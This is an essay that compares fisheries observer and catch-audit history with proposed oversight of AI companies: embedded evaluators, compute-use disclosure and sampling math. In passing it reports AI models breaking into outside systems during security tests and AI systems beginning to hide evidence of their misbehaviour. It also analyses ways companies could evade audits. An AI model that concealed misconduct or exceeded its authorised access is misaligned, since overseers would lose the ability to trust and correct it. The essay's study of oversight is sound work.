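Until 2013, groundfish boats in Alaska between 60 and 125 feet long had to carry an observer on 30% of their fishing days, and the owners largely decided which days. An owner could meet part of the requirement with short trips close to port. In 2011, Craig Faunce and Steven Barbeaux used landing records to compare trips with and without an observer. Differences in how often boats landed fish and how much they landed suggested both that the choice of trips skewed the sample and that crews fished differently when an observer was aboard. The government has since taken over the choice of trips and made it random.

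Hugues Benoît and Jacques Allard, in a 2009 analysis of fisheries in the southern Gulf of St Lawrence, tested separately whether observers had gone on a representative set of trips and whether catches changed when an observer was aboard. They found signs of both biases.

Chad Demarest, an economist at the US fisheries agency, isolated the observer effect more cleanly in New England. He compared each boat's observed trips with its unobserved trips shortly before and after, so that permanent differences between boats cancelled out. With an observer aboard, boats tended to make shorter trips, keep less fish and earn less money. This is strong evidence that observed trips are a poor guide to unobserved ones, though it does not measure illegal discards directly.

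New England crews had a clear motive to act differently when observed. They had to land all legal-size cod, which counted against a small quota. Officials also used discard rates from observed trips to estimate discards on unobserved ones, so an observed trip with few discards could reduce the amount counted against quota for unobserved trips.

Landing records can sometimes reveal that crews discarded fish when no observer was aboard. Canadian scientists have compared the ratio of cod to haddock and pollock in landings from observed and unobserved trips. If boats land 30 tonnes of cod per 100 tonnes of haddock with an observer aboard but 20 tonnes without one, crews may be throwing cod overboard on the unobserved trips. They may also be fishing somewhere else, so the scientists compared trips in the same zone and season.

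The bias isn't universal. *Detection of bias in observer-based estimates of retained and discarded catches* examined two Australian trawl fleets from 1993 to 1995 and found no significant bias over the three years as a whole. For the two fleets combined, the observers' estimates of the retained catch matched reported landings for 10 of 11 species. Each fleet showed some evidence of bias in one of the three years. The comparison with landings covers only the fish that crews kept, so it could miss a crew that landed its normal catch but was more careful about what it discarded with an observer aboard.

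*Probing past precision* (Curtis 2010) suggests why coverage matters so much. When observers come rarely, a fleet can afford to change its behaviour for them. If careful fishing costs $2,000 a trip, a boat that makes 50 trips a year would pay $20,000 at 20% coverage to fish carefully only when observed. At full coverage it would pay $100,000, because it would have to fish carefully on every trip, which is what the regulator wanted.

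In New England, coverage targets had been as low as 14% of trips. In 2022 the federal government approved a plan to aim for 100% for four years, with either a person or cameras aboard, if federal money covered the cost. Without that money, the target can fall to 40%. At 40% coverage, the estimate in the discard example would still be 6 points too low.

### Harassment and deaths at sea

An observer who reports a captain may have to live on that captain's boat for another month. Crews have blocked observers' view of the catch, interfered with their samples and threatened them. Nearly half of the observers who answered a US government survey in 2016 said they had been harassed at work, and many had not reported it.

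Some observers have died or disappeared. Keith Davis, an American, vanished in September 2015 from a cargo ship collecting tuna from fishing vessels in the Pacific. Eritara Aati Kaierua, from Kiribati, died aboard a Taiwanese tuna vessel in March 2020. Police opened a murder inquiry, but medical experts later disagreed about the cause of death. In both cases investigators had to reconstruct what had happened on a ship far from land, where nearly every witness worked for the ship's operator.

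American law makes it an offence to assault, intimidate, sexually harass or obstruct an observer. In 2016 the commission that manages tuna in the western and central Pacific adopted rules for emergencies. If an observer goes missing, the vessel must stop fishing, alert the authorities and search for at least 72 hours. If the crew assaults or seriously threatens an observer who wants to leave, the vessel must arrange for the observer to get off safely. The commission also called for observers to carry their own satellite communicators and rescue beacons, so that they can call for help without the captain's permission.

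These rules work only as well as governments enforce them, because the country where the vessel is registered usually has to investigate its own operator. Evaluators inside AI companies face nothing like this danger, but they depend on the company they are watching for their desks, their computers and most of their information.

### What Anthropic's evaluators may see and publish

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators who would check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He cited as a precedent the supervisors that regulators station inside banks.

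Work began within about a month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from the nonprofit METR had started receiving employee-like access. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, one of the victims of the July attack by OpenAI's agents.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms of this access. The employees have company equipment and work space, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in sensitive categories agreed beforehand, and it decides whether a passage belongs in one of them. METR may disclose that material was redacted and whether an important finding depended on it.

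It is harder to tell how far other companies have followed. Altman promised similar access at OpenAI, and companies that signed a White House accord pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 22 October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents. It said they had found several new weaknesses. This was useful, but testing one system for three weeks is much less than having continuing access to a company.

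Brief access for outside evaluators is already fairly common. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in which METR studied the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the results. These companies can evidently admit outsiders without serious disruption. But the pilot lasted only a month and the participants were willing, so, like a fishing trip that the vessel's owner chose to have observed, it may not show what happens at other times.

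Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts even Anthropic's arrangement, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges wrote this in September, before the terms were public, and Anthropic's decision to give up its veto answers part of the criticism. The point about revocation still stands, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic chose to admit METR and no law obliges it to continue.

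### What outside reviewers have established

Three METR reviews from autumn 2026 give some idea of what different kinds of access can achieve.

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October, five days after the new access began. The reviewers had not had that access and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm.

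They were much less satisfied with the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring seem weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers could therefore judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion and compare what the company told the public with what it wrote internally, but they could not tell what the internal report had left out. Similarly, an official who reads a logbook in port can find contradictions in it but cannot find a haul that the skipper never recorded.

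For its next assessment, METR had much deeper access and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public risk report had put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. In that version, Anthropic said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

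The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3, and only someone with the private figures could correct them. If a cap applied at a factor of 2, the difference between 1.97 and 2 would decide whether the company had to slow down. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

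The public saw little of the basis for these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate reason, particularly for a company that wants the whole field to slow down. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing would give the same reason, and readers cannot tell the two cases apart.

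The table compares the terms of these two reviews with those of METR's (2026) earlier evaluation of a single model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Published | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and 10 working days of remote access to the model | Could review and edit it before METR approved the final version |
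| 20 October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
| 5 November | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

Anthropic could have blocked the October review but left it intact. It cut much of the November review, probably because the November evaluators had seen more that was worth protecting. As access improves, evaluators will learn more, but they may be able to publish a smaller share of what they learn.

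Deeper access can help a company find its own mistakes, even if the evaluator publishes nothing. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of model activity for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during security tests, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling records for METR in August discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

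Anthropic's staff, not METR, found the fourth incident, because they had to assemble the records for someone else. Fishing crews probably also keep better logbooks when they expect an observer to check them against separate notes. The episode suggests that a company may not know which of its records matter, even when it is trying to be open.

### Terms for evaluators under a cap

The most important condition the fisheries record supports for evaluators who enforce a cap is that the company must not be able to prepare for them. They should be present continuously or arrive at times the company cannot predict. The Mythos 5.1 evaluation lasted ten working days, about 4% of a working year, which is close to the observer coverage of Pacific purse seiners in the 1990s. That may be enough to test one model, but a developer that knew the dates could easily keep to its allowance for two weeks. Earlier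 in the year, METR (2026) acknowledged a similar limit in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5. It could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities and thought a more confident assessment would require more time and more information from the company.

One drawback of continuous presence is that people who work together for months become friends. Fisheries rules in Alaska limit how long an observer may spend on one vessel in a year. An AI evaluator may need months to understand a company's systems, so frequent rotation would waste much of that effort. A regulator could instead replace a third of the team at a time to bring in new people without losing everything the old ones had learned.

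Evaluators also need access to internal models and to records of how the company uses its compute. On the date that the August risk report covered, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally. Evaluators who tested only released models would have missed it.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says evaluators have to consider the software around a model, according to EconoTimes. Better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. She also warns that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Fisheries observers avoid much of this problem by using the same forms and sampling procedures on every boat in a programme.

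The comparison with vessels is weakest in how much evaluators can see. A fishing vessel has one working deck, or a few at most, and an observer in the right place can see most of what comes aboard. An AI company may have compute spread over many data centres, some of them rented, and can show an evaluator only part of it. Suppose a cap allows 5% of compute for unpublished work on stronger models. Evaluators see 80% of the company's compute and correctly find that 5% of that portion goes to such work. If the company uses half of the remaining 20% for the same purpose, the true share is 14% of its total compute.

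This is the same error as in the discard example, but it is harder to notice. Fisheries officials can tell from port records how many trips had no observer, whereas an AI evaluator may not know that the other 20% exists. The regulator would need a complete list of the company's data centres, cloud contracts and large computing jobs, and some outside source to check it against. The evaluators should then choose which jobs to examine.

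With a complete list, evaluators could check the split using a fairly small random sample. If they drew 400 chip-hours at random and found that 20 had gone to unpublished work on stronger models, they would estimate that work's share at 5%, with a 95% range of roughly 3% to 7%. Six people could do that every month, provided the records were accurate about what each job was for.

Random samples are much worse at finding rare incidents. If evaluators read 3,000 transcripts and find nothing wrong, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. In a collection of 481 million transcripts, that rate would mean about 480,000 bad ones. Evaluators also couldn't read every suspicious transcript. Anthropic's first scan flagged 9.2 million, and six people each reading 100 a day would take more than 60 working years to read them all.

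Anthropic used Claude to review the flagged transcripts, and outside evaluators would also need AI to do most of the reading. It would be safer to use another developer's model, or at least to test the reviewing model with planted examples of misconduct. In October METR warned that AI systems were beginning to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record model behaviour as critical security infrastructure. An AI evaluator has to allow for concealment by both the company and its models, whereas in a fishery only the crew has a reason to hide the catch.

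Protecting evaluators from retaliation would mainly mean protecting their access. A company could exclude an evaluator who wrote a harsh report, decline to renew the arrangement, or stop answering questions. Evaluators might also soften their findings if they hoped to work for the company later. The law could bar a company from removing an evaluator without the regulator's approval. Interrupted access could also tighten the company's cap automatically, as missing test results would under the rule suggested for setting the limit. The company would then have less to gain from locking evaluators out.

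Company employees need similar protection, because they will often know about a hidden training run before any evaluator does. An observer can look at the deck without help from the crew, but an evaluator often has to ask an engineer what a computing job was for.

Evaluators need their own way to reach an authority that can act, as fisheries observers have with their satellite communicators. METR's main recourse at present is to publish, and Anthropic can redact what METR publishes. Bank supervisors, by contrast, keep most of their findings confidential but report to an agency that can order the bank to change. Under an AI cap, the regulator should receive the full report, and the company's redactions should apply only to the public version. A second outside team could read both versions and state publicly whether the redactions changed the overall impression.

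Companies would worry about leaks, and with some reason. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. It believed they obtained nothing sensitive. A regulator that received full reports from every leading developer would be a more attractive target than METR, and would need security at least as good as the companies it supervised.

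## Self-reported catch, audits and independent cross-checks

Observers and evaluators see only part of what an operator does. For the rest, regulators rely on operators' own reports, such as a skipper's logbook or an AI company's account of how it used its compute. An operator near its limit has a reason to misreport, and some fleets got away with it for decades.

### How false reports came to light

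The Soviet Union signed the international whaling convention of 1946 and began a secret campaign of illegal whaling two years later. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them. In the Antarctic, the fleets killed 48,721 humpbacks and reported 2,710.

Every Soviet whaling fleet carried an inspector to enforce the international rules. But the ministry in charge of whaling appointed and paid him, and crews earned a 25% bonus for meeting its production targets. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) describes how the inspector and an engineer edited the catch records daily or weekly. They deleted calves, undersized whales and protected species, or replaced them with species the fleet could legally catch. The ministry then combined the edited figures from all its fleets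 before sending them abroad. It kept the true figures in secret reports because its scientists and administrators needed them.

The false figures also misled the International Whaling Commission about which whales needed protection. Soviet crews killed large numbers of female sperm whales in the North Pacific and reported them as males. The commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to hunt the smaller females, which the Soviet fleets had already depleted.

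Other countries had reason to be suspicious. In the early 1960s, scientists advising the commission saw that Soviet catch rates and whale lengths followed no sensible pattern, and left most of the Soviet data out of their analysis. Soviet ships returned two tags that researchers had fired into humpbacks, but reported finding them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. Humpback numbers off eastern Australia collapsed within a few years. Yet no member made a formal accusation, partly because the commission had no procedure for reporting another country's violations, and partly because members feared the Soviet Union would leave.

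In November 1993, Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to the Russian president, revealed the truth at a scientific conference. Researchers could then correct much of the record because a few Soviet biologists had kept the original data. One of them, Dmitriy Tormosov, had secretly saved more than 57,000 individual catch records that the rules required staff to destroy.

Norway had proposed international observers in 1954, but they did not sail until 1972. The large-scale illegal catches then ended, but some falsification continued. Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to place observers on each other's ships. According to Ivashchenko and Clapham, at least some Japanese observers knew about illegal catches, at a time when the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan. Crews deceived other observers. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that Soviet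 whalers killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year, and that they had to distract an observer for only half an hour while they cut up a whale.

Market records exposed the next fraud, which involved southern bluefin tuna, an expensive sushi fish. Japan buys most of the world's catch, and in 2006 an independent panel compared the tuna sold in Japanese markets with the catches countries had reported. *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna* (Polacheck and Davies, 2008) put the difference at about 178,000 tonnes between 1985 and 2005. From 1990 onwards, the unreported catch was larger than Japan's entire reported catch.

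Investigators never established for certain which fleets took the fish. Scientists at the CCSBT, the international commission for the species, assumed that Japanese longliners had taken a large share. In the CCSBT's *Review of Japanese SBT Fisheries in the 2006 Fishing Season* (2006), Japan acknowledged catching 7,855 tonnes in 2005 against a quota of 6,065. Japan then required crews to put a numbered tag on every fish and to land only at eight ports, where government inspectors would check the whole catch. It also made it a crime for companies to knowingly buy illegal tuna. The Japan Times' *Tuna shortage to hit next year* (2006) reported that Japan accepted a quota of 3,000 tonnes for the following five years.

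The usual checks had found nothing wrong. Catch rates recorded by observers agreed with those in the logbooks, even in New Zealand waters, where nearly every Japanese vessel carried an observer in the later years. Polacheck and Davies suggest that crews elsewhere may have recorded southern bluefin as another species, such as bigeye tuna, which looks much the same once gutted and frozen. Or they may have fished in closed areas and reported a different location. In December 1996 a surveillance flight found at least 50 longliners in an area that Japan had closed. If either explanation is right, the logbooks could be accurate wherever observers were watching and false elsewhere.

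Market figures were a crude check. Some tuna passed through two markets, so officials counted it twice, and some went directly to supermarkets and never appeared in the auction data. Dealers could also keep fish frozen for several years before selling it. The panel could not agree on one estimate and gave two. Politics slowed the inquiry too. Scientists had raised concerns in the early 1990s, and an analysis of the market data was submitted later that decade but then withdrawn. The comparison still worked because the gap between the reported catch and the market figures was far larger than any plausible error in the market data.

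Buyers' records are a weaker check when the buyer helps with the fraud. Between 2002 and 2005, Scottish skippers landed undeclared mackerel and herring worth about £63 million at factories in Shetland and Peterhead. Because the factories took part, their paperwork agreed with the skippers' declarations. Some factories had secret equipment for weighing the extra fish. Police and forensic accountants later uncovered the scheme.

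Carlos Rafael, in New Bedford, Massachusetts, owned one of the largest fishing fleets in the United States and the dealer that bought its catch. American officials compare a captain's report with the dealer's, but Rafael could make them match without an accomplice at another company. When his boats exceeded their quota for a scarce species, he often had the fish recorded as haddock, for which he had plenty of quota. He misreported about 355 tonnes over four years. In 2015 he tried to sell the business and explained the scheme to undercover federal agents posing as buyers.

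False reports can also overstate the catch. In 2001 Reg Watson and Daniel Pauly built a statistical model that predicted catches from conditions such as water depth and plankton growth. For China in 1999 it predicted about 5.5 million tonnes, but the government had reported about 10 million. Chinese officials won promotion by increasing production, so they had a reason to exaggerate. The inflated figures made the world's catch appear to be growing in the 1990s, but Watson and Pauly estimated that it was shrinking. An AI company would have a similar reason to exaggerate if a law required it to use at least 25% of its compute for safety research, as Lifland and colleagues suggest.

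Matching records are strong evidence of honesty only if a dishonest operator would struggle to make them match. Suppose 80% of operators are honest, and their logbooks agree with the buyers' records 95% of the time. If the buyers are independent, a dishonest operator's records might agree only 10% of the time, and a match would raise the probability that an operator is honest from 80% to 97%. Rafael passed this check for years by writing both records. If dishonest operators can do that, their records also agree at least 95% of the time, and a match leaves the probability at 80% or slightly lower.

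### Random checks in British Columbia

Off British Columbia, Canada, more than 200 small boats fish for halibut, rockfish and other bottom-dwelling species with hooks or traps. Crews used to discard many fish that their licences did not cover, and nobody knew how many. Many crews had only one or two people and could not afford a full-time observer. The government told the industry to find a way to account for the whole catch or lose the fishery. *Monitoring bycatch* (Stanley, McElderry and colleagues, 2009) describes the system that fishers and officials designed, which began in 2006.

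Cameras record whenever the crew sets or hauls its gear, and a satellite receiver records where the boat is. The skipper counts every fish that reaches the surface, kept or discarded, and enters the numbers in a logbook. At the dock, an independent contractor counts and weighs the landed fish. Within two weeks, a reviewer randomly picks about 10% of each trip's hauls (at least one) and counts the fish on the video.

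If the two counts agree within a set tolerance, the skipper's logbook becomes the official record for the whole trip. If they don't, the skipper may have to pay for a review of all the video and take an observer on the next trip. The dockside count catches a different kind of cheating, in which a crew records its fish accurately and then dumps some on the way home. The number landed would then fall short of the number in the logbook.

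The skipper has to complete the logbook before anyone knows which hauls the reviewer will choose. On a trip with ten hauls, a skipper who falsifies one entry has a 10% chance that the reviewer picks that haul, while a skipper who falsifies all ten is certain to have a false entry checked. Someone who falsifies one entry on each of six such trips has a 47% chance of having at least one of those entries checked. Because the risk rises with the amount of cheating, the regulator needs to watch only a small share of the video.

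Stanley and colleagues tested the system on yelloweye rockfish, a species whose discards had worried managers. For the fishing year that ended in March 2009, skippers recorded 72,384 fish and the dockside contractors counted 72,152. The researchers estimated 71,666 fish by scaling up the catch from the randomly chosen video.

The scaled-up figure has a 95% range of about 52,000 to 94,000 fish, which is too wide to reveal a 10% error. The counts from the reviewed hauls are better evidence. Skippers recorded 8,099 yelloweye on those hauls, and reviewers saw 8,101. The skippers could not have known which hauls would be reviewed, so the rest of their logbooks were probably accurate too.

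Because the audit tolerates small errors, a skipper could still leave 5% of the fish out of the logbook, dump another 5% before landing, and pass both tests. Fishers who helped design the system thought this unlikely, because even honest skippers found it hard to count accurately enough to pass. The close agreement on yelloweye supports their view.

The other weakness was missing video. On 6% of trips, reviewers could not check any hauls, and on 9% they fell short of the 10% target. Equipment failed, slime covered lenses, and some fishers neglected to turn the system on. The share of trips below the target had fallen from 15% in the first year, but Stanley and colleagues still recommended looking for skippers whose cameras failed repeatedly. *Validation of Hook-and-Line Catch Estimates* later examined this problem with four other species and found that the reviewed hauls were representative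 and that the system produced good catch figures in most cases.

The audit was also much cheaper than the alternatives. *Catch Accounting using Integrated Monitoring and an Audit Approach* (Stebbins, 2011) gives its cost as about 200 Canadian dollars per day at sea, or 3% of the value of the catch. Reviewing all the video would cost about two and a half times as much, and carrying observers about four times as much. Stebbins worked for the company that did the monitoring, but he took the figures from later research by Stanley and colleagues.

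Logbook audits have since become the most common way to review fishing video, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *How to Review Electronic Monitoring Data While Safeguarding Privacy* (2020). The Nature Conservancy's *Accurately estimating catch* (2025) recommends monitoring every vessel and reviewing a random 20% of fishing activity, twice the rate used in British Columbia.

Somebody also has to check that the audits take place. In testimony carried by openparliament.ca, auditors said Canada's fisheries department had no systematic way of tracking whether catch monitoring met its requirements for coverage and timeliness. To find out, the auditors had to ask officials to search the records.

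### Reported discards after cameras arrived

Cameras can change what skippers write in their logbooks before anyone reviews the video. Australia put cameras on tuna longliners off its east coast in 2015. Timothy Emery and colleagues compared logbooks from before and after, and found that skippers reported more discarded fish and more accidental captures of protected animals once the cameras were installed.

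New Zealand saw the same effect when it began fitting cameras to much of its inshore fleet in 2023. On boats with cameras, reported discards rose by nearly half and reported encounters with albatrosses more than tripled. Crews had probably been leaving many of these events out of their logbooks, since the cameras are unlikely to have made them discard more fish or catch more birds.

The increase does not show how complete the new reports are. If a skipper went from recording 20 of every 100 discarded fish to recording 30, that would also be a rise of half, but 70 fish would still be missing. Researchers need the video to check how many discards go unreported. A count of reported incidents would therefore be a poor measure of whether an AI company has become safer. If a company reports more breaches in the first months of an audit, the regulator should suspect that earlier reports were incomplete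 before concluding that conduct has worsened.

### How a company would report its compute

Verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD) would apply a similar audit to AI. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) divides VCAD into four steps.

First, the company logs every computing job. Each entry records the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, it also identifies the code and data, any AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs that the job started. Auditors need these links to trace work back to a project, because AI agents now start much of it themselves.

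Second, the company classifies the jobs. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit and decides which jobs count as capabilities work, which is any work that helps make models more capable, even if it also improves safety. AI systems and human reviewers share the sorting. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, for example because new chips were not yet running.

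Third, it publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The report includes the method, an error estimate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 projects that the company classed as something other than capabilities work, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used.

Fourth, an outside auditor verifies the report. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it through a channel where false statements are punishable. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and moving later to financial reports or a dedicated law. They expect that chief executives and boards would order more internal checks if they had to vouch for the figures.

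The proposal includes an invented example of a company's compute before and after a cap.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

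The first two rows make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a stricter cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid self-improvement, by about a year. They call this a rough estimate and say a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. Governments would have to use the time to agree on something more durable.

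Classification is the step where misreporting would most resemble labelling another fish as haddock, because the chip-hours can be correct while the label is wrong. The broad definition helps because it stops a company from exempting a project by pointing to some safety benefit. But Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition and that many cases are borderline. Employees might also lean towards the permitted category without meaning to deceive anyone.

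Dean and Larsen say that the basic version of VCAD would not withstand a company determined to evade it. With additional measures, they argue, the error could stay at about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. If that 6% is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reports 15% for capabilities work might be using 21%, or two-fifths more than the cap allows. If it is a share of the reported figure, the true number is at most about 16%. To be confident that use stays below 15%, a regulator could allow for the larger error by setting the legal limit at 9%. Nobody has yet run VCAD at a company that was trying to defeat it, so the 6% is a design target, whereas the British Columbia results came from a working fishery.

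### What a sample of 30 projects can find

Suppose a company mislabels a fraction m of the compute that it reports as other research, and an auditor draws n projects in proportion to their compute. The chance that at least one is mislabelled is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 5% of projects are mislabelled (m) and 30 are drawn (n), the chance of drawing at least one mislabelled project is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The chance is 26% if m is 1%, and 96% if m is 10%. If a company mislabelled 1% of its projects in every report, the chance of drawing at least one of them within ten reports, or about 20 weeks, would be 95%.

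In the example with pacing, other research takes 11% of the company's compute, so mislabelling 5% of that research would hide only about half a percent of the total. If the company mislabelled half of it, it could shift 5.5% of its compute to capabilities work, but the chance that 30 random draws would include no mislabelled project is about one in a billion. Checking 30 projects is enough to catch a large fraud, provided the auditor recognizes a mislabelled project when it comes up.

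That condition is hard to meet. If the auditor recognizes only a fraction q of the mislabelled projects, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − mq)ⁿ. A company that mislabels half its other research, and disguises it well enough to fool the auditor nine times in ten, faces the same 79% chance of detection as one that mislabels 5% with no disguise. The formula also assumes that the auditor's chance of recognizing each mislabelled project is independent of the others. If one kind of disguise always fools a particular auditor, drawing 300 projects instead of 30 won't help, but adding a second auditor with different expertise might.

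The auditor also needs to look at the code, data and results, because if it reads only the company's description of a project, it is comparing two records that the company wrote. Fisheries reviewers can count rockfish on a video with little training, but an AI auditor has to judge what an experiment was for, and two experts may disagree. A regulator could measure q by planting projects whose correct label it knows and counting how many the auditor gets right.

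In British Columbia, skippers finish their logbooks before the reviewer chooses any hauls. An AI company should also have to finalize its log before the auditor draws a sample of entries to check. Every day, it could deposit a digital fingerprint of the log with the auditor, who could use it to detect later changes but not to read the log. The company should also have to keep the underlying records, so that reconstructing them never depends on an employee taking the risk Tormosov took.

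### Checking the total from outside

A random sample of the log cannot find a job that the company never logged. This is the main difference between VCAD and the British Columbia system, where the cameras and sensors make their own record of each haul. For AI, the auditor needs a total that does not come from the company's log. It can start with the chips, since every hour that a chip exists has to appear somewhere:

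chips × hours = logged work + idle time + unexplained time

A company with 100,000 identical chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If it logs 30 million and reports another 7% of the total, or about 2.35 million, as idle, then 1.25 million are unexplained. That is 3.7% of its compute and about a quarter of what a 15% cap would allow. An auditor could notice this gap without knowing anything about AI.

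Several other parties keep records that could confirm parts of the equation.

| Record | Who keeps it | What it can confirm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Chip makers and sellers | How many chips the company bought | Rented chips and delays in installation |
| Electricity | Power supplier | Whether chips were running | What the work was for |
| Cloud bills | Cloud provider | Rented chip-hours | The company's own data centres |
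| Financial accounts | Financial auditor | Spending on chips, power and rent | Short-term changes in use |
| Customer bills | Customers | How much work was for customers | Free services and internal use |

An auditor can use a site's electricity use to check a claim that chips were idle. Suppose each chip and its share of the cooling uses 1,000 watts when busy and 300 when idle. If 7% of 100,000 chips are idle, the site draws 95.1 megawatts. If those chips are secretly working, it draws 100. A good meter can detect that difference of about 5%, but power use also varies with the kind of computing, so the auditor would first have to measure the normal variation. A meter alone would probably not reveal a fraud of 1% or 2%.

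None of these records shows whether work was for safety or capability, so the random sample is still needed to check the labels. The outside records can be used to check whether the list is complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes between checking a party's declared uses of compute and ruling out undeclared ones. Ruling out undeclared uses includes finding unreported data centres, which requires ways to track chips.

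Baker and colleagues describe technical checks that would go further. Devices on the cables between chips could record the data passing through, and secure computers could then repeat part of the declared work to see whether the results match. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system of this kind that doesn't require trusting either side's digital equipment. Such a system would give auditors something closer to the fishing boat's camera, because the record would come from the chips as they worked. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress on them. Interviews and whistleblower protections could begin much sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work.

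Cloud providers could also help detect developers who split a large job into smaller ones to stay below a threshold. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist derive a detection method from what a provider could realistically observe about its customers' work. A provider can do this only for jobs on its own machines, so providers would have to share information to detect a developer that split a job among several of them.

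Independence is harder to arrange in AI than the table suggests. Google develops frontier models, designs many of the chips they run on, and operates the data centres and cloud service. If an auditor compared Google's compute log with its cloud records, the two would probably agree, but this would be weak evidence because Google controls both. Rafael controlled both his boats and his dealership, and their false reports agreed too. For independent records, the auditor would have to go to the chip manufacturers and electricity suppliers. A developer that generates its own power would need a sealed meter, or the auditor would have to check its fuel deliveries.

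Even those who keep independent records may have an interest in the result. A cloud provider could lose a valuable customer by reporting a discrepancy, and several providers have invested in the developers that rent their chips. The Scottish factories were separate businesses from the boats but profited from the same undeclared fish. Japan's decision to make tuna buyers criminally liable suggests one remedy, which is to penalize chip sellers and cloud providers that knowingly confirm false figures.

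The outside totals will rarely match exactly, and some mismatches will be innocent. Just as a tuna caught in one year might be sold two years later, a company may receive chips in March and first use them in June. Auditors would need delivery and installation dates to avoid mistaking those chips for hidden compute. They could check electricity and cloud records with each fortnightly report, and compare everything with purchases and financial accounts every quarter.

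The regulator would therefore have to set tolerances, and a company could exploit each of them, as a skipper could with the logbook and dockside counts. Suppose a company misstates the total logged, the labels, the idle time and the conversion between types of chip, and each misstatement hides capabilities work equal to 2% of its compute. If it reports using 15% of its compute for capabilities work, it is really using 23%, even though every figure is within its tolerance. The auditor should add up the possible errors and apply a limit to the sum.

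The verifier should also track whether errors in a company's reports tend to fall in one direction over time. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true figure, as they roughly did in the British Columbia logbooks. If errors in either direction are equally likely and independent, the chance that 12 consecutive reports err in the company's favour is one in 4,096. This test could reveal a persistent bias too small to stand out in any single report, although some biases would have innocent causes, such as a faulty conversion rate that nobody had corrected.

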